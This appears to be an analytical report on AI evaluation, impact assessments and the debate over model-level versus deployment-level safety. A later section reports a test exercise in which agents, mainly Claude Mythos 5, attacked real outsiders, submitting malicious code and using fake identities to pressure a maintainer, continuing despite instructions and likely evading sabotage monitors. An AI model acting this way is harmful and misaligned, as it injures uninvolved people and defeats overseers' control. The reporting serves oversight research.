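
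OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the assessors chosen but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Access has limited value if the evaluator depends on the company. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, more than 100 signatories call for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds loopholes in a longer standard from the same forum. He argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs at the company,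 past consulting and pending job offers. The standard's rules also can't deal with the worry that a critical evaluator won't be invited back. His example is invented, so it shows how a biased evaluation could pass the standard, but not that one has.

Employee-level access at a developer would still leave out much of what a sociotechnical evaluator needs. METR can examine how Anthropic monitors its models. But to find out whether a benefits office that uses an AI system wrongly refuses people, an evaluator would need the office's files and the results of appeals. Those records belong to the office, and access agreements with a few AI companies do not cover them.

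### Tracing an effect to one product

Harm across a society is hard to attribute to an AI system, because many other things change at the same time and the effect on each person may be tiny. Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, such as a policy change that gives some places access to a system earlier than others.

Suppose trust in the news falls by six percentage points in a region where a chatbot has launched, and by four points in a similar region where it has not. The chatbot's estimated effect is a two-point drop, if trust would otherwise have fallen equally in both regions. If a rival chatbot launched in the first region in the same month, the study can estimate only their combined effect. A company could make attribution easier by randomly choosing which regions get its product first, but only until people in the other regions start using something similar.

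Even a convincing result may come too late to prevent the harm. Forecasts come earlier but rely heavily on assumptions. For example, a forecaster may show that AI can do many of the tasks in a job without knowing whether employers will use it to make workers more productive or to replace them. Accepting an estimate for a whole class of products sometimes makes more sense than waiting for one about a single company. An estimate for the class is enough to justify a rule covering all the products in it, but not to make one company pay for the damage.

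### Whose harm counts

An evaluator has to decide which harms to measure, and an average can hide which users are harmed most. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users write in English and 5% in Somali. If the chatbot misleads 1% of the English speakers and 21% of the Somali speakers, the overall rate is only 2%. An evaluation in English alone would put the rate at 1%.

The people who judge outputs also affect the score. Raters are often unrepresentative of the public, and evaluators commonly combine the raters' judgements into a single label. If nine raters see nothing wrong with a joke and the tenth objects because it insults a group they belong to, a majority vote labels the joke harmless.

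Including more people is only a partial answer. Participation takes time, and studying how a system treats a vulnerable group may require sensitive information that could put its members at risk. Some communities may prefer not to be studied. Weidinger and colleagues recommend documenting these choices and letting affected people take part in the important ones. They also think a legitimate process, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or public deliberation, should set the limit on acceptable harm, and that the limit should vary with the use. For example, a made-up fact matters more in a news service than in a tool for writing stories.

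Some harms will always go unmeasured, so Weidinger and colleagues want people to have a quick way to report harm and get it put right. They also want organisations that deploy AI systems to be able to suspend a system while they investigate.

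## How algorithmic impact assessments work

In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation that uses an AI system follows a set process to identify the system's likely effects, before and during use, and records what it finds. The organisation does much of the examining itself and holds the records about the system. Somebody has to decide when an assessment is required, who answers the questions, whom they consult and what happens if the answers raise concerns. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* divides the process into ten such components and describes how each can fail.

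### From dams to algorithms

The idea of an impact assessment comes from American environmental law. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The agency describes the likely effects and the alternatives, publishes a draft and responds to comments. Opponents can sue if they think the statement is inadequate, and a court can hold up the project. But the Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that the act prescribes a procedure and not a result, so an agency that has properly described the damage may still go ahead with the project.

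Reisman, Schultz and colleagues adapted this model to automated decisions in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a report for the AI Now Institute. They proposed that public agencies disclose the systems they use or plan to buy, assess them for bias and other harms, let outside researchers examine them, and invite public comment before buying anything. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment as well as an unfair decision.

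Canada was already designing its own version. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper from that period, predicted that assessments would support better decisions and public confidence. It also pointed out that an assessment is evidence of due diligence and could limit an institution's liability, which gave the institution its own reason to want the form completed.

### Who must assess, and when

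Canada's directive on automated decisions covers about 97 federal institutions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the government, says in its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that a department must comply if it uses a system to make or support a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and the system replaces or assists human judgement. This applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive covers a tool that summarises a claimant's file for a caseworker, but not one that checks whether an applicant is 18, because that check takes no judgement.

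The duty covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones that they significantly change. It also covers pilots that affect real clients. The directive does not apply to the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems or private companies. Canada has no general AI law that covers private companies, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

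A senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment. Staff complete it when they start designing the system, and again before launch to check that it describes what they built. They must consult the department's lawyers from the start, and the Secretariat also tells them to involve privacy and diversity specialists. They then publish the results in English and French on a government website. A person who receives a decision must be told how to challenge it, but the April 2023 version of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives nobody a way to challenge the assessment itself. It also doesn't require consultation with the people affected, which was central to the AI Now proposal, as was a way to challenge the assessment.

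### Scoring a case

The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department takes to mitigate it. Points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, out of 169, and points for the mitigation answers add up to a separate score, out of 77. Under the current rules in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that gets at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The table combines these levels with the main requirements in the April 2023 directive, which the government has since amended.

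| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a human | By a human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
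| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Publishing a paper about the system in a peer-reviewed journal can replace the expert review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the human decision at the top two levels as a current requirement.

Suppose a Canadian federal department buys a chatbot like the one in the benefits office and scores it as follows.

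| Risk area | Maximum | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 26 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 91 |

The raw score is 91 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III. If the department gets at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80%), its score falls by 15% to 77.35, or 46%, and the chatbot drops to Level II. Getting fewer than 62 points doesn't lower the score, and getting more doesn't lower it any further. At Level II, the department may let the chatbot refuse claims without a human decision, which is roughly the change in staff rules that caused forty households a week to lose their money.

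Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that consulted nobody could still get the other 67, or 87%, and qualify for the deduction.

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because it gives no credit for unproven safeguards, but on risk questions it makes the system look safer. If our department couldn't answer questions that would have added seven points, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the chatbot would be at Level II without any deduction.

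Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment, under an older version of the scoring, in which the deduction lowered a raw score of 54 to 46. Because the formula is fixed, outsiders can check the arithmetic. But the level depends on points that civil servants chose in advance, and a department close to a boundary can see exactly which answers would change its level.

### What the Canadian assessments reveal

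Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half for systems in the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

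It is hard to say how many assessments there should have been. In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of it. The register lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. About 160 of the systems (39%) were in production, far more than the 22 assessments, but 86% of all the systems were for internal use, and many of those probably fall outside the directive. The register fields described in the paper do not include an impact level, so a reader can't tell from them which systems needed an assessment and never got one. The entries also rarely mention how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures.

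A published assessment can still miss what people experience. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only officers can refuse anyone. The immigration department rated the system Level II and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer. The department described bias tests and audit trails in the assessment but repeatedly noted that the documents were not public.

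The researchers compared this with posts by applicants on Reddit. Applicants traded guesses about how much money they needed in the bank and how long they would wait. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to visit before the birth and feared that another refusal would count against them later. The comparison suggests that the questionnaire gives too little weight to waiting. A sorting system can affect people without refusing them, because it influences whose application moves quickly.

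The posts are weaker evidence that the system itself did harm. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts concerned visitor visas, and people who post about their visas are not typical applicants. The people posting also couldn't tell whether the software, an officer or a backlog had delayed them. A better-designed assessment would have to separate those causes, for example by publishing waiting times for each of the system's categories.

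### Europe and California

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before a deployer first uses certain high-risk AI systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

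The assessment under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act has no score and no equivalent of Canada's four levels. The deployer sends the results to the national regulator but does not need its approval. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, though entries on policing and migration are not public. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't require it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report for a Spanish coalition of civil society groups, calls for active participation and more effective transparency.

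A deployer can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider. This saves work. A Government of the Netherlands (2024) report on a pilot of a similar assessment recommended coordinating the work where municipalities use the same algorithm. But two offices with the same chatbot can have very different staff rules, and the provider may know nothing about either office's rules. A shared assessment is safest for questions about the model, such as whether it gives the correct savings limit.

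The EU planned to apply Article 27 from August 2026 but has postponed it, along with its other rules for these high-risk uses, until 2 December 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet of how deployers will behave under it.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated systems in significant decisions about people, such as those on lending, housing, jobs or health care. A business must weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy in a written risk assessment. According to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*, the rules do not cover a system if a human reviews and analyses its output and can change it. A lender whose staff do this for every applicant is therefore exempt, whereas Canada's directive would cover a department that worked the same way. California's approach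 spares businesses in which people really do decide, but it relies on regulators being able to tell whether staff are reviewing the output or only signing off on it.

California's rules took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess systems they were already using, and must start sending summary information to the regulator in April 2028. They don't have to publish the assessments. Starting in January 2027, they must also notify people about these systems.

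| | Canada | EU, Article 27 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Federal departments | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law |
| Covered if a human decides? | Yes | Often | No, if the human properly reviews the output |
| Who sees the result | The public | The regulator, with a public summary from many public authorities | The regulator |
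| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2020 | Starts in December 2027 | In force, with the first deadline at the end of 2027 |

These duties are politically fragile. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess them every year. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law that drops this requirement. The US federal government has kept a similar duty for its own agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but it still requires them to assess the impact of AI that affects matters such as housing and benefits. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, welcomed that requirement.

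### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is narrower. It lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which employers judge for themselves. The researchers called the absence of a posting "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is complying, mistaken or hiding a bad result.

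The city has done little to check whether companies comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

People can learn little about how an employer hires, even from a posted audit. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 5%, which includes 7% of the men and 3% of the women, the ratio for interviews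 is 0.43.

The audit can also use data from several employers that use the same tool. It doesn't cover whether recruiters follow the scores, whether the scores predict good work, or how the tool treats disabled or older applicants. Employers also don't have to stop using a tool with a poor ratio. The law therefore puts much more scrutiny on the tool than on its use. However, the audit produces a number that different auditors should be able to reproduce, which few broader assessments do.

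### When impacts drift away from harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that impacts differ from harms. A harm is something that happens to a person, such as losing a flat after a wrongful refusal, while an impact is something an institution has agreed to measure and act on. Regulators, companies and experts decide together what counts as an impact, so harms to people who aren't part of that process may not be counted.

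The benefits office could define its impact as the number of refusals that claimants overturn on appeal. If it wrongly refuses 40 households a week and ten of them appeal successfully, it reports an impact of ten. If it then makes the appeal form longer and only four succeed, the reported impact falls by 60%, even though the office still wrongly refuses 40 households a week and more of them stay unpaid. This measure has the same weakness as cost in the health programme, but here the office being judged can influence the measure directly.

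One reply is that no regulator can act on harm in general, so somebody has to choose what to count. Metcalf and colleagues largely accept this, but they want affected people to help make the choice, and someone outside the institution to be able to judge the results and impose consequences. San José, California, provides a practical example of public participation. The city tested cameras with software that looked for potholes and illegal dumping, but also for tents and vehicles that people were living in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how its staff worked with the city's privacy office on an assessment that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and help set its scope. Engineers testing whether the software recognised a tent would have had no reason to ask whether the city should be looking for tents.

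Andrew Selbst, the legal scholar who led the work on abstraction traps, is more worried about companies. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he points out that regulators need companies' knowledge, so they tend to write open-ended duties and let companies fill in the details. Managers and lawyers then interpret those duties in ways that suit the business, so a requirement to consider harm to the public can become a form about legal risk. Companies have in effect written the rule if regulators and courts later accept that form as good practice.

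*Impact assessment in governments*, a Scottish Government review of policy assessments in general, concludes that many are limited, or missing for the policies that most need them. The review draws on a small and rather old literature, and adds that academics find it easier to criticise assessments than to praise them.

Canada's fixed questionnaire partly addresses Selbst's concern because a department can't rewrite the questions, though it can still aim for answers that score well. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that the government also require continuous monitoring and safety cases for advanced systems. That would give departments more room to argue about their own circumstances, so reviewers would need the skill and authority to reject bad arguments.

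Selbst still supports assessments because he thinks they can make organisations deal with harm early and create records from which outsiders can learn. Companies that frustrate the first purpose may still leave useful records if they have to share them. The Canadian visa system is evidence for this. The department's assessment probably understated the effect of waiting on applicants, but researchers could show this only because the department had to publish the assessment.

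## The case for intervening at the model

An impact assessment covers one AI system in one institution, but the institutions that use AI often get their models from the same few developers. One developer can therefore change how AI behaves in thousands of institutions, including many that will never carry out an assessment. This argument for intervening at the model is strongest for severe harms, because the people most likely to cause them don't carry out impact assessments, and because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

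### Why rules for each sector leave gaps

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues first made this case in full in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and critics argue that a focus on models serves such companies. They wrote about "frontier" models, which are highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and other people can adapt it to many tasks. The dangers they described included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control.

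Many existing and proposed AI rules applied to particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought these rules were useful but would miss some of the worst risks, partly because a dangerous ability may appear without warning. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error falls smoothly, but its score on a particular task can jump. Their examples of such jumps were in arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledged that other researchers dispute the finding.

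A model's abilities can also change after release. Users got better answers from existing models just by asking them to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator and a search engine can do more than the same model without them. A regulator who supervises hospitals and courts can't know who will discover a dangerous ability, and the person who does may well be a criminal.

The same reasoning makes a developer's own tests less reassuring, since nobody can try a general-purpose model on every task. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want outside experts to examine models before release, and developers to repeat their risk assessments when someone discovers a new ability after release. They also accept that safeguards can fail, because users keep finding ways to get around the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

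Failures become much harder to correct once copies of a model have spread. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Anyone with suitable computers can run a model if they have its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A developer can't suspend people who run their own copies, watch for misuse or correct those copies, so it can control every copy only before release.

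Withholding a model only delays the spread of its abilities. Anderljung and colleagues report that other developers commonly matched or improved on a new result within one or two years. The delay may give people time to prepare defences, but withholding models also has drawbacks, because open models make AI cheaper and let outside researchers check developers' claims. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good and would restrict it only for models that might be dangerous.

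Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to report on their most advanced models and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. They suggested identifying these models by starting with those that took a very large amount of computing power to train, and cited an estimate of 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is a proxy for danger, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the health programme. A developer with better data or methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues also admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law.

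### Companies that modify other companies' models

A foundation model often goes to other developers, who modify it before it reaches users. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) extended the argument to these "downstream developers" in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. For example, a software firm might fine-tune a general model by training it further on a smaller set of data about housing rules, then sell the result to benefits offices.

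A downstream developer can increase the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. For example, if the original developer trained the model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, a downstream developer could override that training. Williams and colleagues also cite research in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model.

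This complicates the simple argument, because a fix to the original model may not last until the model is in use. Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, but those developers range from individuals to large corporations worldwide, and many know too little about the original model to assess it. The original developer knows the model but can't foresee every modification. If the law put every duty on original developers, they might forbid useful changes to protect themselves, and a regulator might have no way to step in when their precautions failed. Governments could instead rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, which would burden companies least but might not be enough.

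Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and legal duties for original developers to limit the risks from modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. Governments would add duties for selected downstream developers if those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. But restrictions on fine-tuning work only while the original developer controls access to the model. Anyone with the necessary skill and computers can retrain a model whose weights are public, so for open models the decision about release matters most.

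### How far a fix reaches

Suppose a model contributes to 1,000 harmful incidents a year, spread evenly among the organisations that deploy it. The developer can make a change that prevents 90% of incidents across all deployers. Alternatively, each deployer can install a safeguard that prevents 95% of its own incidents, but only 40% of deployers do.

| Measure | Incidents prevented where it applies | Share of use covered | Incidents left |
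|---|---|---|---|
| Model fix | 90% | 100% | 100 (10%) |
| Deployer safeguard | 95% | 40% | 620 (62%) |
| Both, if they work independently | – | – | 62 (6.2%) |

The deployers' safeguard works better than the model fix where it is installed, but it leaves about six times as many incidents overall. It would have to cover roughly 95% of use to match the model fix.

The comparison changes if harm is concentrated in a few places. If the deployers who install the safeguard account for 90% of the incidents, perhaps because they are large hospitals, only 145 incidents remain. A model fix may also miss some users, such as those who keep an old version. If only 70% of use moves to the corrected model, 370 incidents remain. A regulator choosing between the two measures therefore needs to know both how well they work and who will adopt them.

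Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is an example of a fix with wide reach, although tuning at each hospital contributed to the improvement. A developer's mistakes can spread equally widely, as the benefits chatbot's wrong savings limit would have.

### What a model cannot know about a request

A change that prevents 90% of a harm may also prevent a lot of useful work. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of innocent ones. For every million requests, the results are:

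| | Harmful | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 900 | 49,950 |
| Allowed | 100 | 949,050 |

The filter refuses more than 55 innocent requests for each harmful one it stops, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false. That is worthwhile if a harmful answer does at least 56 times as much damage as a needless refusal. Real help with a biological weapon would easily meet that standard, but help with cheating on homework might not.

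In their essay for AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a filter often can't perform even this well, because the model lacks the necessary information. A phishing email and an ordinary email from a colleague might both mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't included in the request to the model. If harmful and innocent requests look identical, further training can't help a filter tell them apart, and it will block the same share of both. To stop 900 of 1,000 phishing emails, it would also have to block 899,100 of the 999,000 innocent ones.

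Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

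They grant a few exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can refuse to produce it without any context. They also make an exception for the reproduction of memorised copyright material. They had listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture agreed. They still consider a refusal to generate any nude images a worthwhile trade-off, because users lose much less from it than from a refusal to write any emails.

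They also limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They say studying the model makes sense where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, agreed with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not with their title. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, he uses the title phrase to mean that the model is sometimes a sensible place to intervene. The dispute is therefore partly about words. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly asking whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone, while O'Keefe is asking where to act. Nobody can tell from a request for an intimate image whether the person shown consented, but the model may still be the best place to prevent the harm.

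One of Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defences, monitoring accounts for misuse, also depends on the few companies that run the models. A company can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more than a single request, and suspend the account if it finds misuse. This control is part of the AI system rather than the model, but it has the main advantage of a model fix because one company can apply it to many users. In 2024, outsiders had little evidence of how well it worked because developers published little about it.

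### When the model takes the harmful action itself

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mostly about people who ask a model for something and then misuse the answer. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, so it may have context that a chatbot lacks. It can also cause harm that nobody asked for.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting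 harm.

The seven models that took part behaved very differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious case with simulated internet responses to find out how much the model contributed. They started from the summary Mythos 5 had of its own work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, it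 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not continue the attack in any replay.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model attempted the final harmful step and, when a model stopped before that step, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for stopping |
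|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

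The scenarios stayed the same while the models changed, so these results are good evidence that the choice of model affects the risk. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attempted the final step far less often, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's 0% is not very reassuring, because that model mostly stopped when it met practical obstacles, and a more capable model might get past them.

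It is less clear that the newer Claude models are better aligned. They flagged a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra might behave differently with real tool results, because its reasoning described the ones it received as fabricated in 89% of runs.

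### What the test setting contributed

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, both normal practice for measuring the most a model could do. Nobody had built a way to monitor the agents as they worked. Some instructions also contained an error that made the exercise look impossible within the rules, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the information it needed.

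Changing this setting was the most dependable remedy, because none of the models in the table could have reached the maintainer without a connection to the outside world. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic similarly believes that four separate incidents in its own security tests would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

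Deployers often can't use the same remedy, because an agent that books travel or answers customers needs to reach the outside world. Anthropic argues that its models should behave well even when other safeguards fail. Other controls sit between the model and the setting. Anthropic found that the filters it supplies with a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a fault in the model can weaken a safeguard outside it. Monitors that look for sabotage in a model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning would have led them to conclude that the targets were simulated.

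### How far alignment training carries over

A fix to a model reaches every use at once only if what the model learns in training also affects its behaviour elsewhere. The evidence for this is mixed. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attempted the final step in 1% or fewer of AISI's scenarios. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its own incidents, the same two models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The tests counted different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a low rate in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

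Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training of Mythos 5 may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would explain why its answers about harm differed from its actions, but the researchers lacked the training details they needed to check. Anthropic has some evidence that more training helps. On a test it had kept separate from training, adding alignment exercises reduced what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue with the task.

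Poor generalisation reduces the advantage of a model fix but may not remove it. Suppose the fix in the earlier example prevents 90% of incidents in the 40% of use that resembles the training, and only 30% in the rest. Of the 1,000 incidents, 460 would remain. That is fewer than the 620 left by the deployers' safeguard, but more than four times the number the developer would expect from tests that resembled the training.

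## The charge that model-centric safety hides questions of power

A fix at the model can reach every office that uses it, so the developer that chooses the fixes has influence over millions of people who never chose the developer. Critics from computer science, law and the social sciences argue that model-centric safety makes this influence hard to see and hard to challenge. Their argument goes roughly like this:

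1. If safety is a property of the model, making AI safe is a technical problem.
2. Technical problems go to people who have the necessary skills and access to the models.
3. Many of those people work for AI companies or depend on a few funders, so the companies and funders decide which harms count.
4. Questions that no change to a model can answer leave the agenda. They include who owns the systems, who does the low-paid work of labelling data, whether people consented to the use of their data, and whether a community may refuse a system altogether.

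In the benefits office, a supplier that thought this way would correct the savings limit and test the chatbot for bias. It would have no reason to ask whether claimants wanted a chatbot, or whether the city should have spent the money on more caseworkers. As with Winner's tomato harvester, nobody needs to have planned this result.

No step in the argument logically guarantees the next. A government can hire its own technical staff, as Britain did for AISI, and legislators can set limits on technical matters, as they do for drinking water. The argument is about what tends to happen, so it depends on evidence about who does the work, who pays for it and what they leave out.

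### From fairness to power

The computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri made an early version of this charge in the 2020 *Nature* essay *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power*. Kalluri argued that people can stretch the words "fair" and "good" to cover almost any AI system. Face recognition for police surveillance, for instance, could count as fair if it worked equally well on everyone. Kalluri wanted researchers to put less effort into giving decision-makers accurate information and more into helping the people affected to investigate, contest or even dismantle a system.

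The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe put a similar argument into mathematical form in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They pointed out that common definitions of fairness require equal treatment only for people of equal "merit", which means whatever the decision-maker wants to select for. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two districts. In one district 60 would do the job well, and in the other, where the schools are worse, 40 would. The employer can't tell who they are, so it hires 50 from each district at random. With a system that identifies every good worker, it would instead hire exactly those 100. This would treat equally able people alike, but it would change the split between the districts from 50–50 to 60–40.

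Kasy and Abebe therefore recommended measuring a system's effect on inequality and asking who chooses its objective. An auditor can work backwards from a system's decisions to find how much weight it would have to give each person's interests for those decisions to be the best available. If a lender's decisions are best only if its applicants' welfare counts for nothing, the auditor has learned something about who controls the system. This requires estimates of how each decision affects each person, which auditors often lack.

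Both works criticise research on fairness, but the question about objectives applies to alignment too, because its definition doesn't specify whose intentions count.

### Who built the safety field

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies how a group of people worried about extinction became influential. It describes them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's ideas came largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student could join a reading group, get a job at an AI company, and then read safety papers on the same forums that had influenced their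 choice of career.

Money helped the community spread. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study, said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the community was not very big in 2022 but had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that philanthropies have placed journalists in major newsrooms, and that the pursuit of AI more capable than people gets far more money than work on everyday harms.

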